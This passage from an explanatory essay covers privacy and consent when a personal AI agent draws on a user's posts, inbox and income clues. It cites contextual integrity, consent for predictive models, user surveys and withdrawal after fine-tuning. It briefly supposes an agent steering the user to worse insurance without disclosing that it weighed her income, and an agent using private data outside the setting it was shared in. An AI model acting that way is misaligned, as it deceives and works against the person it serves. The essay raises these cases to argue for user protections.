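Dana's remark about payday is the same kind of clue. The agent could respond by checking with her before making a donation she may not be able to afford, or by steering her towards worse insurance without telling her that it had considered her income. She would be safer giving the agent figures, such as "no more than $20 a month to charity", and telling it which decisions her finances should affect.

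### Permission to use the posts

Dana may be happy for her agent to read her posts but object if the shelter reads them to decide how much to ask for. Privacy researchers use the term "contextual integrity" for the idea that a use of information should fit the setting in which the person shared it. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that an agent violates contextual integrity when it uses an email about someone's pension to choose a flight, even if the person likes the seat. On this view, permission to read Dana's inbox to arrange meetings doesn't include permission to estimate her wealth.

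Earp and colleagues argue that people should ideally give permission in advance and say which sources a predictor may use, and that nobody should override a refusal to include social media. For patients who never gave permission, they suggest asking a proxy or using only public material such as blogs and posts. But public availability seems a weak substitute for consent. Dana wrote her posts to find homes for dogs, and she probably never imagined a program using them to predict whether she would want life support.

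Most of Fell's participants preferred to give general consent, be told about each use and be able to opt out. Most were also willing to share more data if it would make the agent better. But they overestimated how good the agent already was, so they may have been agreeing to a worse deal than they thought. An agent should be able to show how much a new source of data improves its accuracy before asking for access to it.

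Dana also can't consent for the people who wrote to her, including her mother, her landlord and friends who told her things in confidence. Earp and colleagues point out that freely available models can be run on a person's own computer. Doing this would keep the messages in Dana's inbox from reaching a company, but the agent could still use them in its decisions.

Dana should also be able to withdraw her consent. If the agent looks up her posts when it needs them, she can delete one and the agent will no longer find it. But fine-tuning spreads the content of her posts throughout the model, and deleting a post afterward doesn't change the model. To be sure of removing a post's influence, the builders might have to retrain the model without it.
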